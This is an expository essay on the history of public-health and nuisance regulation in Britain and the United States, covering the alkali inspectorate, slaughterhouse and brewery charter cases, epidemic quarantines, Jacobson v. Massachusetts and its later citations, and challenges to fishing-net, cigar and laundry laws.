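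The standard could therefore become stricter without a new Act, but it was vague, like the American rule that steamboats carry "suitable" lifeboats. It worked better in the alkali trade because the inspectors were chemists who answered to one central office. The standard also limited what inspectors could demand. An owner who had installed the best available equipment had met the standard, even if a bad smell remained.

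Few works employed a chemist in the 1860s, so the inspectors advised managers on how to run their plant. They could therefore be accused of helping one firm against another. Smith's annual reports to Parliament identified each works only by a registration number, which protected its commercial secrets but kept its neighbours from knowing how it had performed.

Smith avoided prosecuting where he could, partly because of his experience as an expert witness in an 1857 pollution case, and later inspectors rarely needed to prosecute. HackerNoon's *Alkali manufactories*, a reprint of an article from about 1889, reports that inspectors were visiting 1,057 works and took only two firms to court in 1888. About 2 per cent of the acid gas escaped that year. A. M. Chance, who owned a chemical works, called inspection "a distinct benefit to, rather than a tax upon" the owners.

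The Environment & Society Portal's *England passes first Alkali Acts* concludes that the Acts cut emissions significantly despite several loopholes. The case for crediting the law is stronger here than for explosives, because Gossage's tower had existed for 27 years before Parliament required the results it made possible, and works were still releasing huge amounts of gas. But condensing the gas also gave manufacturers an acid they could sell, so some might eventually have condensed more of it without an inspector.

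### One company for New Orleans

Any British alkali maker could stay in business by meeting the limit. In 1869 Louisiana instead closed every existing slaughterhouse around New Orleans and required all the butchers to work on the premises of a single new company.

The law's stated purpose was to protect health. Balkan's *Revisiting the Slaughter-House Cases (1873)* describes a city afraid of another cholera epidemic. People blamed the disease on polluted water, and slaughterhouse waste was a main source of the pollution. Cholera spreads through human sewage, so the law offered less protection against it than its supporters hoped. But droves of cattle and heaps of offal were a real nuisance in a crowded city, and the law required the new site to be downriver.

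The statute, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), gave a corporation of seventeen named people the sole right to land and slaughter animals for 25 years. The right covered three parishes with an area of 1,154 square miles and between 200,000 and 300,000 people. About a thousand people there worked in the meat trade. In return for its monopoly, the company had several duties and limits:

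- It had to build, by 1 June 1869, a slaughterhouse that could handle 500 animals a day, or lose its charter.
- It had to admit any butcher whose animals had passed inspection, and paid $250 each time it refused.
- It could charge no more than $1 for each head of cattle, 50 cents for a hog or calf and 30 cents for a sheep, goat or lamb.
- It also kept the head, feet, gore and entrails of every animal except hogs.

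A full day of slaughtering cattle would bring the company $500 in fees, plus the by-products and its charges for landing and keeping the animals. If it successfully sued a butcher for working elsewhere, it kept half the fine.

The butchers filed hundreds of suits, arguing that the law violated the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments by taking away their trade and giving it to a favoured few. Opponents also accused the company's promoters of bribing legislators to pass it. If they did, that would explain why Louisiana chose these seventeen people, but it would not settle whether the city needed to move its slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four without deciding whether the bribery had happened.

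Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the majority, thought it beyond dispute that a legislature could decide where a large city slaughtered its animals, and that to do so effectively it had to forbid slaughtering everywhere else. A butcher could still kill, prepare and sell his own meat, but he had to do the killing in a particular building and pay a regulated fee. Miller reasoned that if Louisiana had given the same building and powers to the city of New Orleans, the butchers would have been in exactly the same position and nobody would have called the law unconstitutional. He expected a private company to enforce the rules better than ordinary officials, because it had a financial interest in catching offenders.

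Justice Stephen Field, dissenting, accepted that the state could move the trade and inspect the animals, but thought those two provisions achieved everything the law could do for health. He argued that if one company could slaughter safely in a district of more than a thousand square miles, others could do so there under the same inspection. He called the health argument for the monopoly a "shallow" pretence, and warned that a legislature able to grant this privilege for 25 years could grant it for ever, or extend it to grain or any other article of commerce.

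Field's argument about health was stronger than Miller's. Miller's comparison with a city slaughterhouse shows that butchers could face the same restriction without a private monopoly, but it doesn't show that the monopoly made anyone safer. A single site is easier to inspect than many, but Louisiana could have let several firms build side by side. Miller conceded that the wisdom of the monopoly "may be open to question". He argued that the question was for the legislature to decide, and that American and British legislatures had always granted exclusive privileges. Lurie (2005), who co-wrote a history of the litigation, notes that much of the commentary on the decision has been negative. Most of that criticism concerns Miller's narrow reading of the Fourteenth Amendment rather than his view of slaughterhouses.

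### A brewer with a charter

Louisiana had promised its company 25 years, but the Boston Beer Company believed that Massachusetts had made it a more lasting promise, because its 1828 charter created it to make "malt liquors in all their varieties" and set no end date. In 1869 the state banned their sale, and it later seized some of the company's beer on the way to its premises. The United States Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts, and the Supreme Court had long treated a corporate charter as a contract, so the company argued that the ban was unconstitutional.

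In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Beer Company v. Massachusetts* (1878), Justice Joseph Bradley gave two reasons for rejecting this claim. First, the company's charter had adopted an 1809 statute that let the legislature change or repeal the charter, so the company had agreed to later regulation. Second, even without such a clause, a legislature could not contract away its power to protect life, health, property, good order and public morals. These objects, he wrote, "demand the application of the maxim, *salus populi suprema lex*". The charter gave the company no greater right to brew than any citizen had, and the state could take that right from both.

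Levy, in *Boston Beer Company v. Massachusetts 97 U.S. 25 (1878)*, thinks the first reason should have been enough, and credits the second with introducing the doctrine that the police power is inalienable. The doctrine has a strong practical justification, because without it a company could obtain a permanent exemption from one legislature, perhaps before anyone understood the danger, and leave every later generation to live with it. The drawback is that investors cannot fully rely on a state's promises, so they may refuse to build something the public needs, or demand more money to build it.

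Bradley said he did not mean that the state could take existing property without compensation, but he assumed that the company had brewed the beer in question after the ban. Nine years later, Peter Mugler, whose Kansas brewery was built before prohibition, learned that this protection did not cover a building's lost value.

### The works in the swamp

The Northwestern Fertilizing Company had a stronger claim than the brewers. It turned dead animals and offal from Chicago's slaughterhouses into fertilizer at a works about thirteen miles south of the city. When its owners built there, the land was swampy and almost uninhabited. In March 1867 Illinois granted the company a fifty-year charter that authorised such works anywhere in Cook County south of a certain line, and the company's site was south of that line.

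The village of Hyde Park then grew around the works. The Illinois courts found that the stench spread for miles and made people nauseous. In 1869 the legislature gave the village wide powers over nuisances, but barred it from using them against the company for two years. After that the village banned anyone from carrying offal through its streets or running an offensive business within its limits. In January 1873 it arrested the crew of a train bringing offal to the works on the only railway that served them, and a court fined each man $50.

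In *Fertilizing Company v. Hyde Park* (1878), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. Justice Noah Swayne read the company's charter strictly against it. "Silence is negation, and doubt is fatal to the claim," he wrote, and the charter did not expressly promise immunity from the law of nuisance. The village's earlier charter, which the legislature had passed three days before the company's, did protect the fertilizer business from the village. Swayne reasoned that the legislature would have put this protection in the company's charter too if it had meant the protection to be permanent.

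The company had also arrived before its neighbours, but Swayne gave this no weight. He held that the owner of a nuisance must end it when people come to live nearby. He relied on an old New York case about churchyard burials, where the court said that anyone who buys property must expect to give up a use that becomes harmful as the neighbourhood fills up.

Justice William Strong dissented, arguing that the legislature knew the works would smell. Chicago was producing enormous quantities of offal, and the state had deliberately authorised a nuisance to a few people in a swamp to relieve hundreds of thousands in the city. The company had spent more than $200,000 in reliance on that decision. Strong wrote that if the state could make the company move once, it could do so fifty times, until the company had nowhere left to work.

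Miller agreed with the result but not with Swayne's main argument. The Court already allowed states to bargain away their power to tax, and he saw more reason to let a state make a limited-term contract to have a nuisance removed from a city. He thought the public should pay if it later needed to destroy the company's rights. He voted for the village only because the charter named a large area and no particular site or railway, so the company could still use its rights elsewhere.

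The justices had partly changed sides since 1873. Miller and Strong, who had voted to uphold the slaughterhouse monopoly, now thought that a charter could protect a company from the police power. Bradley and Swayne, who had voted against the monopoly, each wrote an opinion defeating a chartered company. Bradley and Swayne were consistent if they objected to special privileges, because a monopoly and an exemption from nuisance law both give one firm something that its neighbours and rivals lack.

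### Who was there first?

Swayne's rule and its opposite both produce an unfair result. To use invented figures, suppose 200 building lots near the fertilizer works sell for $600 each because of the smell and would sell for $1,000 without it. Closing the works would add $80,000 to their total value. The buyers would receive this gain even though they had already paid less because of the smell, and it would come at the expense of the company, which would lose its site.

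If arriving first were a complete defence, the works could make 200 lots stink indefinitely without buying any of them. Whoever owned the swamp when the company arrived would lose the $80,000 without having had a say. Other firms would also have a reason to rush to the edges of growing towns, because an early start would give them a permanent right to pollute.

Swayne accepted the first result to avoid the second. The Hyde Park law softened the first by giving the company two years to look for another site, though that was short for a plant with a fifty-year charter. The English Act of 1875 was gentler on existing works. An owner who used the best practicable means escaped its fines, although section 111 left neighbours free to sue him for nuisance. That seems fairer where good equipment removes most of the harm, as it did for muriatic acid. It does less for people living beside a works whose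 smell nobody knows how to control, because they may have to sue for themselves.

Moving a works also does not get rid of its waste. Chicago's offal still had to go somewhere, and the next site might have had neighbours too. Hyde Park had no reason to consider those neighbours or the people of Chicago when it passed its ordinance. The state legislature answered to the residents of all three places, so it was in a better position to choose a site, but it had left the choice to the company.

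### Safety rules that help the firm already there

Section 112 gave existing bone boilers in England a commercial advantage, because only new businesses needed the authority's consent to open. If the authority refused every newcomer, the town kept its dirtiest works and protected their owners from competition.

Field's objection in the New Orleans case suggests a useful test for such rules. If a newcomer who met the same conditions would be just as safe, excluding the newcomer does nothing for safety. The slaughterhouse monopoly fails this test. The English consent rule fails it when an authority turns away a clean modern works, but passes when the town already has as much smoke or stench as its people can stand and another works would add to it. Even then, the authority could have asked the oldest works to make room.

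The Alkali Act passes this test, because its limit bound old and new Leblanc works alike. A uniform rule can still hurt small firms, as Captain Nolan complained of the Explosives Bill. According to the article reprinted by HackerNoon, smaller alkali works were closing while larger ones grew. Inspection may have contributed, but Leblanc makers were also losing business to a cheaper process for making soda, which would have hurt weak firms in any case. The manufacturers' part in drafting the Act is similarly ambiguous. Parliament needed their knowledge of what a condensing tower could achieve, but they had every reason to propose a limit that their own works could meet.

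A new Louisiana constitution abolished the New Orleans monopoly in 1879, before its 25 years were up, and the company sued to keep its exclusive rights. In *Butchers' Union v. Crescent City* (1884) the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that a legislature could not contract away its power over public health. Miller, who had upheld the monopoly eleven years earlier, wrote the opinion.

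## Epidemics: acting quickly on uncertain science

The Supreme Court ruled in 1884 that Louisiana could not bargain away its power over public health. That power covered people as well as slaughterhouses. During an epidemic, officials could hold a healthy passenger on a ship, move a sick tenant out of a house, or fine a resident who refused vaccination. They often acted while doctors disagreed about how the disease spread, and some of the theories they relied on were wrong.

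### Ships, houses and goods

In a maritime quarantine, port officers kept an infected ship's passengers, crew and cargo away from the town until the danger seemed to have passed. New York had a statute against infectious diseases by 1784. Ten years later, as Chief Judge Hunt recounted in *Metropolitan Board of Health v. Heister* (1868), the legislature let the governor, or the mayor in his absence, do anything else thought necessary to carry out the statute. By 1830 city officials could also remove or destroy anything dangerous to public health.

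On land, officers usually confined patients to their homes and cut the house off from its neighbours. This was meant to limit the disease to as few people as possible, but it protected those outside by putting the people shut in at greater risk. In 1866 cholera broke out among people from the steamship *San Salvador* on Tybee Island, near Savannah. The army's *Report on Epidemic Cholera* counts 202 cases and 116 deaths, including 18 deserters who reportedly died in the woods. Of the ten white civilians living on the island, nine caught cholera and five of them died, while the tenth fled and was said to have died of it inland. The troops stationed in Savannah had no cases.

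### New York's board in the cholera year

New York City had a board of health from 1805, but it tended to act only after disease had broken out, according to the history website Virtual New York. In 1865 local physicians surveyed the city and described its filth in more than three hundred pages, while cholera was spreading through Europe. The state legislature responded on 26 February 1866 by creating a much stronger board for New York, Brooklyn and the surrounding counties.

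The New York Legislature's *An Act to Create a Metropolitan Sanitary District and Board of Health* gave seats on the board to four appointed commissioners, three of them physicians, along with the port's health officer and the police commissioners. The board could declare any building or business a nuisance if it was dangerous to life or health "in the opinion of said Board". It could order the owner to clean it, alter it or stop using it.

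In the prosecution of the Sands brothers for storing gunpowder, the state had to convince a jury before it could punish anyone. Under the 1866 Act, the board issued its order first and the owner objected afterwards. An owner who applied within three days of receiving the order was entitled to a hearing, but only before the board itself, which normally had to suspend or modify the order in the meantime. If the owner did nothing, the police or the board's own workers could carry out the order, and the board could recover the cost from the owners and occupants and from any rent due on the property.

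The board could also move people with contagious diseases and offer free vaccination. If pestilence threatened, it could take measures that no statute mentioned, but only with the governor's written approval. The emergency legally existed only as long as the governor and the board together proclaimed it.

By April the board had issued seven thousand orders to remove manure, dead animals and refuse, according to Virtual New York. Business owners objected to the expense, and local politicians feared losing the jobs and contracts they handed out. Some owners obtained injunctions. In *Coe v. Schultz*, the dispute Sutherland recorded, the board had ordered a fertilizer works at Hunter's Point to stop until no fumes could escape, and a temporary injunction blocked the order. In December 1866, the New York Supreme Court read the Act as giving the board no authority to call something a nuisance if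 it clearly could not be one at common law.

The first cholera case appeared on 1 May on 93rd Street, in a fairly wealthy area, and two more followed downtown within a week. The board sent crews to disinfect and board up the homes, and moved the other residents to hospital tents for observation. No more cases appeared until the first week of June, when the disease began to spread, mostly in poor districts. The board turned an army barracks into a hospital and trained men to respond to new cases. Cholera killed 1,137 New Yorkers that year, a much smaller share of the population than in the city's previous epidemic.

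Virtual New York credits the board with limiting the epidemic. The quiet weeks in May support this, but the three early cases might not have spread even without the board. Water supply also made a large difference elsewhere. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Bethnal Green* records 612 cholera deaths in that London district in 1866. The officer thought neighbouring Shoreditch had a lower death rate because nearly all its water came from a different company. New York's total therefore can't show how many lives the board saved.

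A butcher named Heister later challenged the board's rules, which banned slaughtering south of a certain line and restricted the hours for driving cattle through the streets. New York's highest court ruled against him. Hunt held that limiting how Heister used his property did not take it from him, much as the Supreme Court later reasoned about Mugler's brewery. Heister also had no right to a jury, because health officers had acted without juries since the state's earliest years. Hunt thought a hearing after the board's first decision protected an owner as well as a hearing before it.

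That is convincing when the order takes effect only after the hearing, but a later hearing would do little for an owner whose goods the board had already destroyed in an emergency. Heister had also refused to argue before the board that his business was safe, so the court did not have to decide what would happen if an owner produced good evidence and the board ignored it.

### Foul air or contagion

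Doctors disagreed about how cholera spread. Some believed that it passed from person to person, while others blamed miasma, meaning poisonous air from rotting matter. In January 1866 Boston's aldermen ordered a thousand copies of the City of Boston's *Asiatic Cholera*, in which the city physician discussed whether the disease was contagious.

Both sides had evidence. Cholera often got past quarantines, which suggested a local cause, but some people fell ill after contact with earlier patients. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* describes a compromise, contingent contagionism, which held that a disease might be contagious in foul air but not in clean air. The lecturer in *Facts Connected with the Recent Spread of Cholera* had taught the miasma theory because it explained more of the known facts than any other, but he reported that doctors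 in America and England increasingly blamed patients' discharges. Those doctors were right, and the discharges spread cholera mainly by contaminating water.

The choice of theory mattered because quarantine stopped trade, while cleaning put the cost on landlords and taxpayers. Heurteloup (1832), in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, argued that even if cholera were sometimes contagious, it would be bad logic to starve 50,000 people by restricting commerce to save 10,000 from the risk of infection. An 1838 review in *Periscope* proposed that in doubtful cases people should act as if the worst were coming, provided that their precautions did not add seriously to the evil. The reviewer then rejected quarantine because it hurt commerce and had failed in other countries. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires a fair idea of whether the precaution works.

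In *A Report on Epidemics and Endemics*, a doctor in New York State who preferred cleaning to quarantine admitted that if people acted on his doctrine and it was wrong, many would die.

The table compares what believers in miasma expected from four measures with what each could do against cholera.

| Measure | Expected effect if foul air was the cause | Actual effect on cholera |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing manure and dead animals | Less poisonous air | Little |
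| Disinfecting a patient's home | Less poisonous air | Could kill the bacteria in the patient's discharges |
| Emptying sewage into rivers | Cleaner air in town | Could infect people who drank the river water |
| Holding infected ships | None | Could delay the disease's arrival, at the passengers' risk |

New York's crews could therefore do some good even if they misunderstood the disease. Draining marshes similarly helped against malaria. Doctors blamed the marsh air, but drainage also removed the water where mosquitoes bred.

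English reformers were less fortunate. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes how Edwin Chadwick and other leading reformers believed the miasma theory, which held that foul air caused disease. For a time in the 1840s and 1850s, towns banned cesspits and sent house and street refuse straight into rivers, which made sense only if the smell was the danger. In 1849 the physician John Snow published evidence that cholera victims shared water rather than air. But officials were mainly collecting the facts that their own theory made important. Their death statistics recorded such things as the height of the land, because people thought miasma stayed low. William Farr, who published the figures, added the victims' water supply only in 1853.

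### San Francisco, 1900

In March 1900 health officers found several cases of bubonic plague in San Francisco's Chinatown. About 25,000 of the city's 350,000 people were Chinese. By May the city's board of health and the federal quarantine officer, J. J. Kinyoun, were refusing to let Chinese residents leave the city unless they had been inoculated with Haffkine's prophylactic, an early plague vaccine. White residents could leave without the injection, and Chinese residents could go anywhere within the city.

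Wong Wai, a Chinese resident of San Francisco, sued on behalf of all the city's Chinese residents. In *Wong Wai v. Williamson*, Morrow (1900) ruled for him in the federal circuit court. The officials had offered no evidence that Chinese people were more likely to catch plague, and the rule took no account of where a person had lived or whether they had been exposed. The rule also made no medical sense, because San Francisco required the Haffkine vaccine for people leaving an infected place, while the Surgeon General's own instructions said that it was for people about to enter one and could kill someone who already had the disease.

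At the end of May the city closed off twelve blocks with more than 10,000 people inside. The police line ran behind some houses on the edge so that their non-Chinese occupants stayed outside it. Officials also talked about burning Chinatown to the ground, according to *The board of health burned down a section of the city’s Chinatown*. The title refers to Honolulu's board.

Jew Ho, a grocer who could no longer serve his customers outside the quarantine line, brought the second case. Morrow (1900) struck down the quarantine that June in *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al*, for two reasons. It let people from supposedly infected houses mix freely with thousands of others, which was likely to spread plague. It also applied only to Chinese residents, so officials were enforcing it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", a phrase from a Supreme Court decision on the city's laundry rules. Morrow's injunction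 still let the board isolate particular houses it had reason to think were infected.

The board's doctors said nine people had died of plague, while the physicians on Jew Ho's side said nobody had. Morrow wrote that he personally found Jew Ho's physicians convincing, but he left the question to the board. If health officers even suspected an infectious disease, he said, they had a duty to act without waiting for every physician to agree.

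Morrow was wrong about the plague, which a federal commission confirmed early in 1901. Fortunately, he had not ruled on the board's diagnosis, and he did not need to, because the quarantine was unreasonable even if the diagnosis was correct. His medical assumptions were also incomplete, since plague spreads mainly through the fleas of infected rats, which quarantining a single house could not reliably stop either.

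### The Cambridge smallpox order

Five years later the Supreme Court considered a health order that applied to a whole city and had much better medical evidence behind it. Massachusetts let a local board of health require everyone to get a smallpox vaccine, which the board had to provide free, if the board thought this necessary for public health or safety. An adult who refused had to pay five dollars, about $186 in 2025 dollars. The statute exempted children who had a doctor's certificate but had no such exemption for adults.

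On 27 February 1902, with smallpox increasing, the Cambridge board of health ordered vaccination for everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated since 1 March 1897. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused. He said vaccination had caused him long and severe suffering as a child, and that his son had also reacted badly. The trial judge excluded his evidence that vaccination was dangerous. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him five dollars and ordered him held until he paid. According to his own lawyers, no state at the time vaccinated people by force.

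In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice Harlan, who had also written the decision against Peter Mugler's brewery, began by saying that liberty does not include a right to be free of every restraint. He said that nobody had a right to do as he liked with his body or his belongings without regard to the harm this might cause other people. This extended the rule against using property to injure others (*sic utere tuo*) to a person's own body.

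Harlan argued that a community could defend itself against an epidemic just as a state could defend itself in war. The government, he wrote, could draft a citizen into the army or hold a healthy person on a ship where there had been cholera. The comparison supports a general power to restrict people for the community's safety, but a draft is an extreme example for a case about a small fine.

Harlan then left the choice between rival medical theories to the legislature, not to a judge or jury. A court could intervene only if a health law had "no real or substantial relation" to its stated purpose or plainly and beyond all question invaded constitutional rights. He took most of this test from his own opinion in Mugler's case, which Morrow had also quoted in San Francisco.

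The evidence for vaccination was strong. A footnote to the opinion gives figures for an epidemic in the German town of Chemnitz in 1870–71. Of 53,891 vaccinated people, 1.77 per cent caught smallpox, compared with 46.3 per cent of 5,712 unvaccinated people, about 26 times the rate. Any differences in age or wealth between the two groups are unlikely to explain so large a gap. An English royal commission had also concluded that vaccination made smallpox less likely and less severe.

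Harlan weakened his case by approvingly quoting a New York court's view that lawmakers may act on what the people believe promotes the common welfare, "whether it does in fact or not". Popular belief is a poor test of a health measure, especially when the public already dislikes the people the measure will affect.

But the opinion also contains several limits:

- The Massachusetts law applied only when a board found vaccination necessary, and smallpox was already spreading in Cambridge.
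- Courts could stop a measure that went far beyond what public safety reasonably required.
- They could also protect particular people from arbitrary or oppressive treatment.
- Harlan would not assume that the law applied to an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous. Forcing it on such a person could be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree".

Jacobson did not benefit from the last of these because he had offered to prove only that he had suffered from vaccination as a child, not that he was unfit for it in 1902. Justices David Brewer and Rufus Peckham dissented without giving reasons, so it is unclear whether they objected to compulsory vaccination itself or to the exclusion of Jacobson's evidence.

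### England's conscience clause

Parliament made vaccination of infants compulsory in 1853. Public vaccinators treated 408,825 infants the next year, up from an average of 180,960 in the years before, according to an encyclopedia that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted. An Act of 1871 required local poor-law boards to appoint vaccination officers, which made the law harder to avoid. Parliament later gave objectors an exemption that the American courts refused Jacobson.

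Parents could be fined repeatedly for the same unvaccinated child, so a determined objector paid far more than Jacobson did. The repeated fines hurt poor families most and gave the anti-vaccination movement a steady supply of sympathetic defendants. The royal commission recommended ending the repeated penalties, although it was convinced that vaccination worked.

The Vaccination Act 1898 went further by letting a parent avoid the penalty if, within four months of the birth, he satisfied two magistrates that he conscientiously believed vaccination would harm the child's health. He did not have to show that his belief was correct. Some magistrates were reluctant to accept that objectors were sincere, and in 1907 Parliament replaced the hearing with a simple written declaration.

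The exemption reduced the conflict without requiring Parliament to decide that the objectors were right. It also left their children, and anyone those children might infect, more exposed to smallpox. This risk was small while exemptions were few and scattered, but it grew where many objectors lived close together. The same rule would have been much harder to defend in Cambridge during an outbreak.

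### What courts have made of *Jacobson*

In 1922 the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson* to let a Texas city keep unvaccinated children out of school even without an outbreak. Five years later, in *Buck v. Bell*, it upheld the compulsory sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia had classed as mentally deficient. Justice Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He ignored most of Harlan's opinion in *Jacobson*. Virginia faced no epidemic, and the operation was permanent and protected nobody from infection.

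Courts began citing *Jacobson* often again during Covid-19. In March 2020 Texas postponed most non-urgent surgery and applied the order to abortions. A federal appeals court allowed this in April and treated Harlan's test as the rule for any constitutional right during a public health emergency. That reading made the case much broader than it had been in 1905, when the Court considered a general claim to liberty and a five-dollar fine.

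The Supreme Court moved away from this reading in November 2020, when it blocked New York's limits of ten or twenty-five people at religious services in areas with many infections. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a separate opinion that *Jacobson* did not justify suspending the ordinary constitutional tests during a pandemic. He also pointed out that Jacobson himself could have avoided vaccination by paying the fine.

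The Court continued to allow state vaccine mandates. In 2021 it refused, by six votes to three, to block Maine's requirement for health workers, which had no religious exemption. In 2022 it stopped a federal vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers because Congress had not given the agency that power, a ruling that did not affect the states' authority.

The Los Angeles school district required its employees to be vaccinated against covid. Some of them argued that the vaccine reduced the recipient's symptoms but did not stop transmission, so it was medical treatment that protected no one else. In 2024 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that *Jacobson* would not apply if the employees could prove this. A larger group of the court's judges rejected that view in July 2025. They held that *Jacobson* applied if officials could reasonably have concluded that the vaccine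 protected public health, even if it did not actually prevent transmission.

The 2025 ruling follows Harlan closely on who should judge the medical evidence, but less closely on injury to others. That argument was easy to make for smallpox because vaccination protected the recipient and the neighbours. If a state can require vaccination mainly to keep the recipient healthy, the same reasoning could support compulsory treatment for many non-contagious illnesses. A state could answer that severe cases fill hospitals and so affect other patients, but it would need evidence that this was a serious danger.

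Vaccination rules are now also being challenged on religious grounds. In December 2025 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider its decision against Amish schools that had broken New York's vaccination rules.

Judges also disagree about how long officials should receive the benefit of the doubt. In the first weeks of an epidemic nobody has good evidence, and people may die if officials wait for it. After eight months, officials can reasonably be expected to explain why a shop may stay open while a church may not. New York's Act of 1866 partly addressed this problem by limiting the board's extraordinary powers to a proclaimed period. *Jacobson* has no rule about when deference should end, and Harlan did not need one to decide whether a man should pay a five-dollar fine.

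## How courts limited the power and how it was abused

Harlan's test in *Jacobson* gave health officers wide discretion, but by 1905 courts had been striking down police laws for half a century. They struck down laws that did not really aim at health or safety, used means unsuited to that aim, burdened people too heavily, singled out a group, or denied the owner a hearing. The worst was a San Francisco fire rule that the city used to close Chinese laundries while other owners' laundries stayed open.

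### Fifteen fishing nets

The most compact statement of the test comes from a case about fishing nets. New York allowed only hook-and-line fishing within a mile of the shore along part of Lake Ontario. Another statute declared any illegal net a public nuisance, let anybody destroy it and required game officers to do so. An officer named Steele seized and destroyed fifteen nets belonging to fishermen at Black River Bay. The fishermen sued for $525. A jury valued the nets at $216, but the state's appeal courts ruled for Steele.

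In *Lawton v. Steele* (1894), Justice Henry Brown of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a state using its police power had to show that the interests of the public generally, and not those of a particular class, required the restriction. It also had to show that the means were reasonably necessary for the purpose and "not unduly oppressive upon individuals". The legislature's own opinion on these points did not bind the courts.

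Brown thought the net law met the test. It protected a public food supply from equipment that could wipe out young fish along with grown ones. Destroying the nets was the surest way to stop the offence. The burden was light because a net was worth about $15, and a court case over it would have cost the state much more.

Three justices dissented over the means. Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote that officers could protect the fish just as well by taking the nets out of the water and keeping them, and that a constitutional right was no weaker because the property was cheap. Brown had argued that nets were hard to remove without damage, but that was a weak answer here because Steele had taken the nets away before destroying them, and some were already on the shore.

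The law's aim is also open to question. According to *Class, Conservation, and the Police Power in the American Gilded Age* (Meyer, 2022), New York restricted netting, which local people did for a living, to protect sport fishing by affluent tourists. The fishermen had also sued the president of the county's Fish and Game Association, claiming he had helped instigate the seizure, but the jury cleared him. A ban on nets can preserve fish for everybody even if tourists asked for it, so this history does not prove that conservation was a pretence. But Brown never asked whether a particular class had obtained the law for itself, though that was the first part of his own test.

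### Cigars in tenements

A New York law of 1884 is an example of how the police power failed. It was titled an Act "to improve the public health", and it banned making cigars on any inhabited floor of a tenement. A tenement meant a house in which more than three families lived and cooked separately. The ban applied only in cities of over 500,000 people, which meant New York and Brooklyn, and it exempted ground floors with a cigar shop.

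Two days after the Act passed, police arrested a cigar maker named Jacobs. He lived with his wife and two children in a four-storey house, with one family on each floor, and made cigars in one of his seven rooms. Nobody could smell tobacco anywhere else in the building. His work would have been legal if only three families had lived there.

The New York Court of Appeals unanimously held the Act void in *In re Jacobs* (1885). Judge Earle, writing for the court, accepted that *salus populi* could justify the police power in extreme cases, but said a health law had to actually relate to health, whatever its title. He found it "plain that this is not a health law." He reasoned that the Act could not have been meant to protect cigar makers, because they could do the same work anywhere except in a tenement. It could not have been meant to protect the other tenants either, because it gave no protection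 to three very large families living in one house.

On Earle's view of the facts, the Act would fail Brown's later test. The Act did nothing for public health, so no restriction was necessary, and it forced a man to give up his trade or rent a second room.

Earle's reasoning is weaker than his conclusion suggests. The gaps in the Act could have come from compromise or poor drafting. Legislatures often start with the most crowded places, as Philadelphia did when it banned new wooden houses only east of Tenth Street, and the number of families in a house is a rough measure of crowding. The exemption for a floor with a cigar shop is much harder to explain. Earle was also sure that tobacco work was harmless to the neighbours, and he knew of no evidence that it harmed even the workers, a belief doctors no longer share. The state had given him little reason to doubt it, since by his account nobody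 had argued, even in his court, that making cigars endangered public health. With some medical evidence, the Act would probably have passed the test Harlan applied twenty years later.

The encyclopedia entry *Jacobs, In Re 98 N.Y. 98 (1885)* describes the decision as exceptionally influential and traces much of it to the argument of William Evarts, a famous lawyer whom Jacobs "somehow" managed to hire. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours. The Court later abandoned this attempt to narrow the police power.

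### Cattle and steam engines

A law with a genuine safety aim could also go too far. Missouri barred all Texas, Mexican and Indian cattle from entering the state for part of each year. The Supreme Court agreed that a state could keep out animals with contagious diseases, but it rejected this ban because it covered healthy cattle too. Covering harmless cases did not always invalidate a law, since Shaw had upheld a harbour line that stopped harmless wharves along with harmful ones. But Missouri's ban also interfered with trade between states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. And it fell on owners of cattle from outside Missouri, most of whom could not vote there, while the harbour line applied to every owner along the same Massachusetts shore.

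Maryland's highest court considered an oppressive burden in *Baltimore v. Radecke* (1878). Baltimore had let a carpenter and box-maker named Radecke run a steam engine on condition that he remove it on six months' notice from the mayor. The mayor gave notice, Radecke kept the engine, and the city tried to collect a penalty.

The judges pointed out that the city could have regulated how steam engines were built and used, or banned them from certain districts. Either rule would have reduced the danger and left the engines useful. Instead, the ordinance let one official ruin a business, and perhaps enrich its competitors, out of enmity or favouritism that would be hard to prove. The court refused to enforce it. Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted this reasoning at length in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), a case with clear evidence of favouritism.

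### The San Francisco laundries

San Francisco was a windy city of mostly wooden buildings, and its laundries kept fires going to heat water and irons. One ordinance banned public laundries in part of the city from washing or ironing between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Owners there also needed certificates from the health officer that their drains were adequate and from the fire wardens that their stoves were safe. Gillman, Graber and Whittington report in *Barbier v. Connolly* that a laundry owner named Barbier got five days in prison for breaking the ban on night work.

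In *Barbier v. Connolly* (1885), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the rule. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a city built of wood could reasonably want such fires out at night and was the proper judge of whether it needed the rule. The Fourteenth Amendment forbade laws that favoured some people over others in the same position, but this rule treated every laundry in the district alike.

Two months later, in *Soon Hing v. Crowley* (1885), the U.S. Supreme Court decided a Chinese laundry worker's challenge to an almost identical ordinance. He said the city's elected supervisors had passed it out of hatred, to drive the Chinese out of business. Justice Field replied that judges could infer legislators' motives only from the text of a law or the way it operated. Even a hostile motive would not make this rule unlawful unless the city enforced it only against the Chinese, and nobody claimed that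 it did.

Field's answer still allowed supervisors who wanted to hurt the Chinese to do a good deal of harm with a rule that treated all laundries equally. In 1880 the Chinese owned about 240 of San Francisco's 320 laundries, so about three-quarters of the laundries restricted by such a rule would be theirs.

In 1880 the supervisors had also passed two orders that made it a crime to run a laundry without their consent, except in a brick or stone building. About 310 of the city's 320 laundries were wooden, as were nine-tenths of its houses. The orders did not specify what an owner had to do to get consent.

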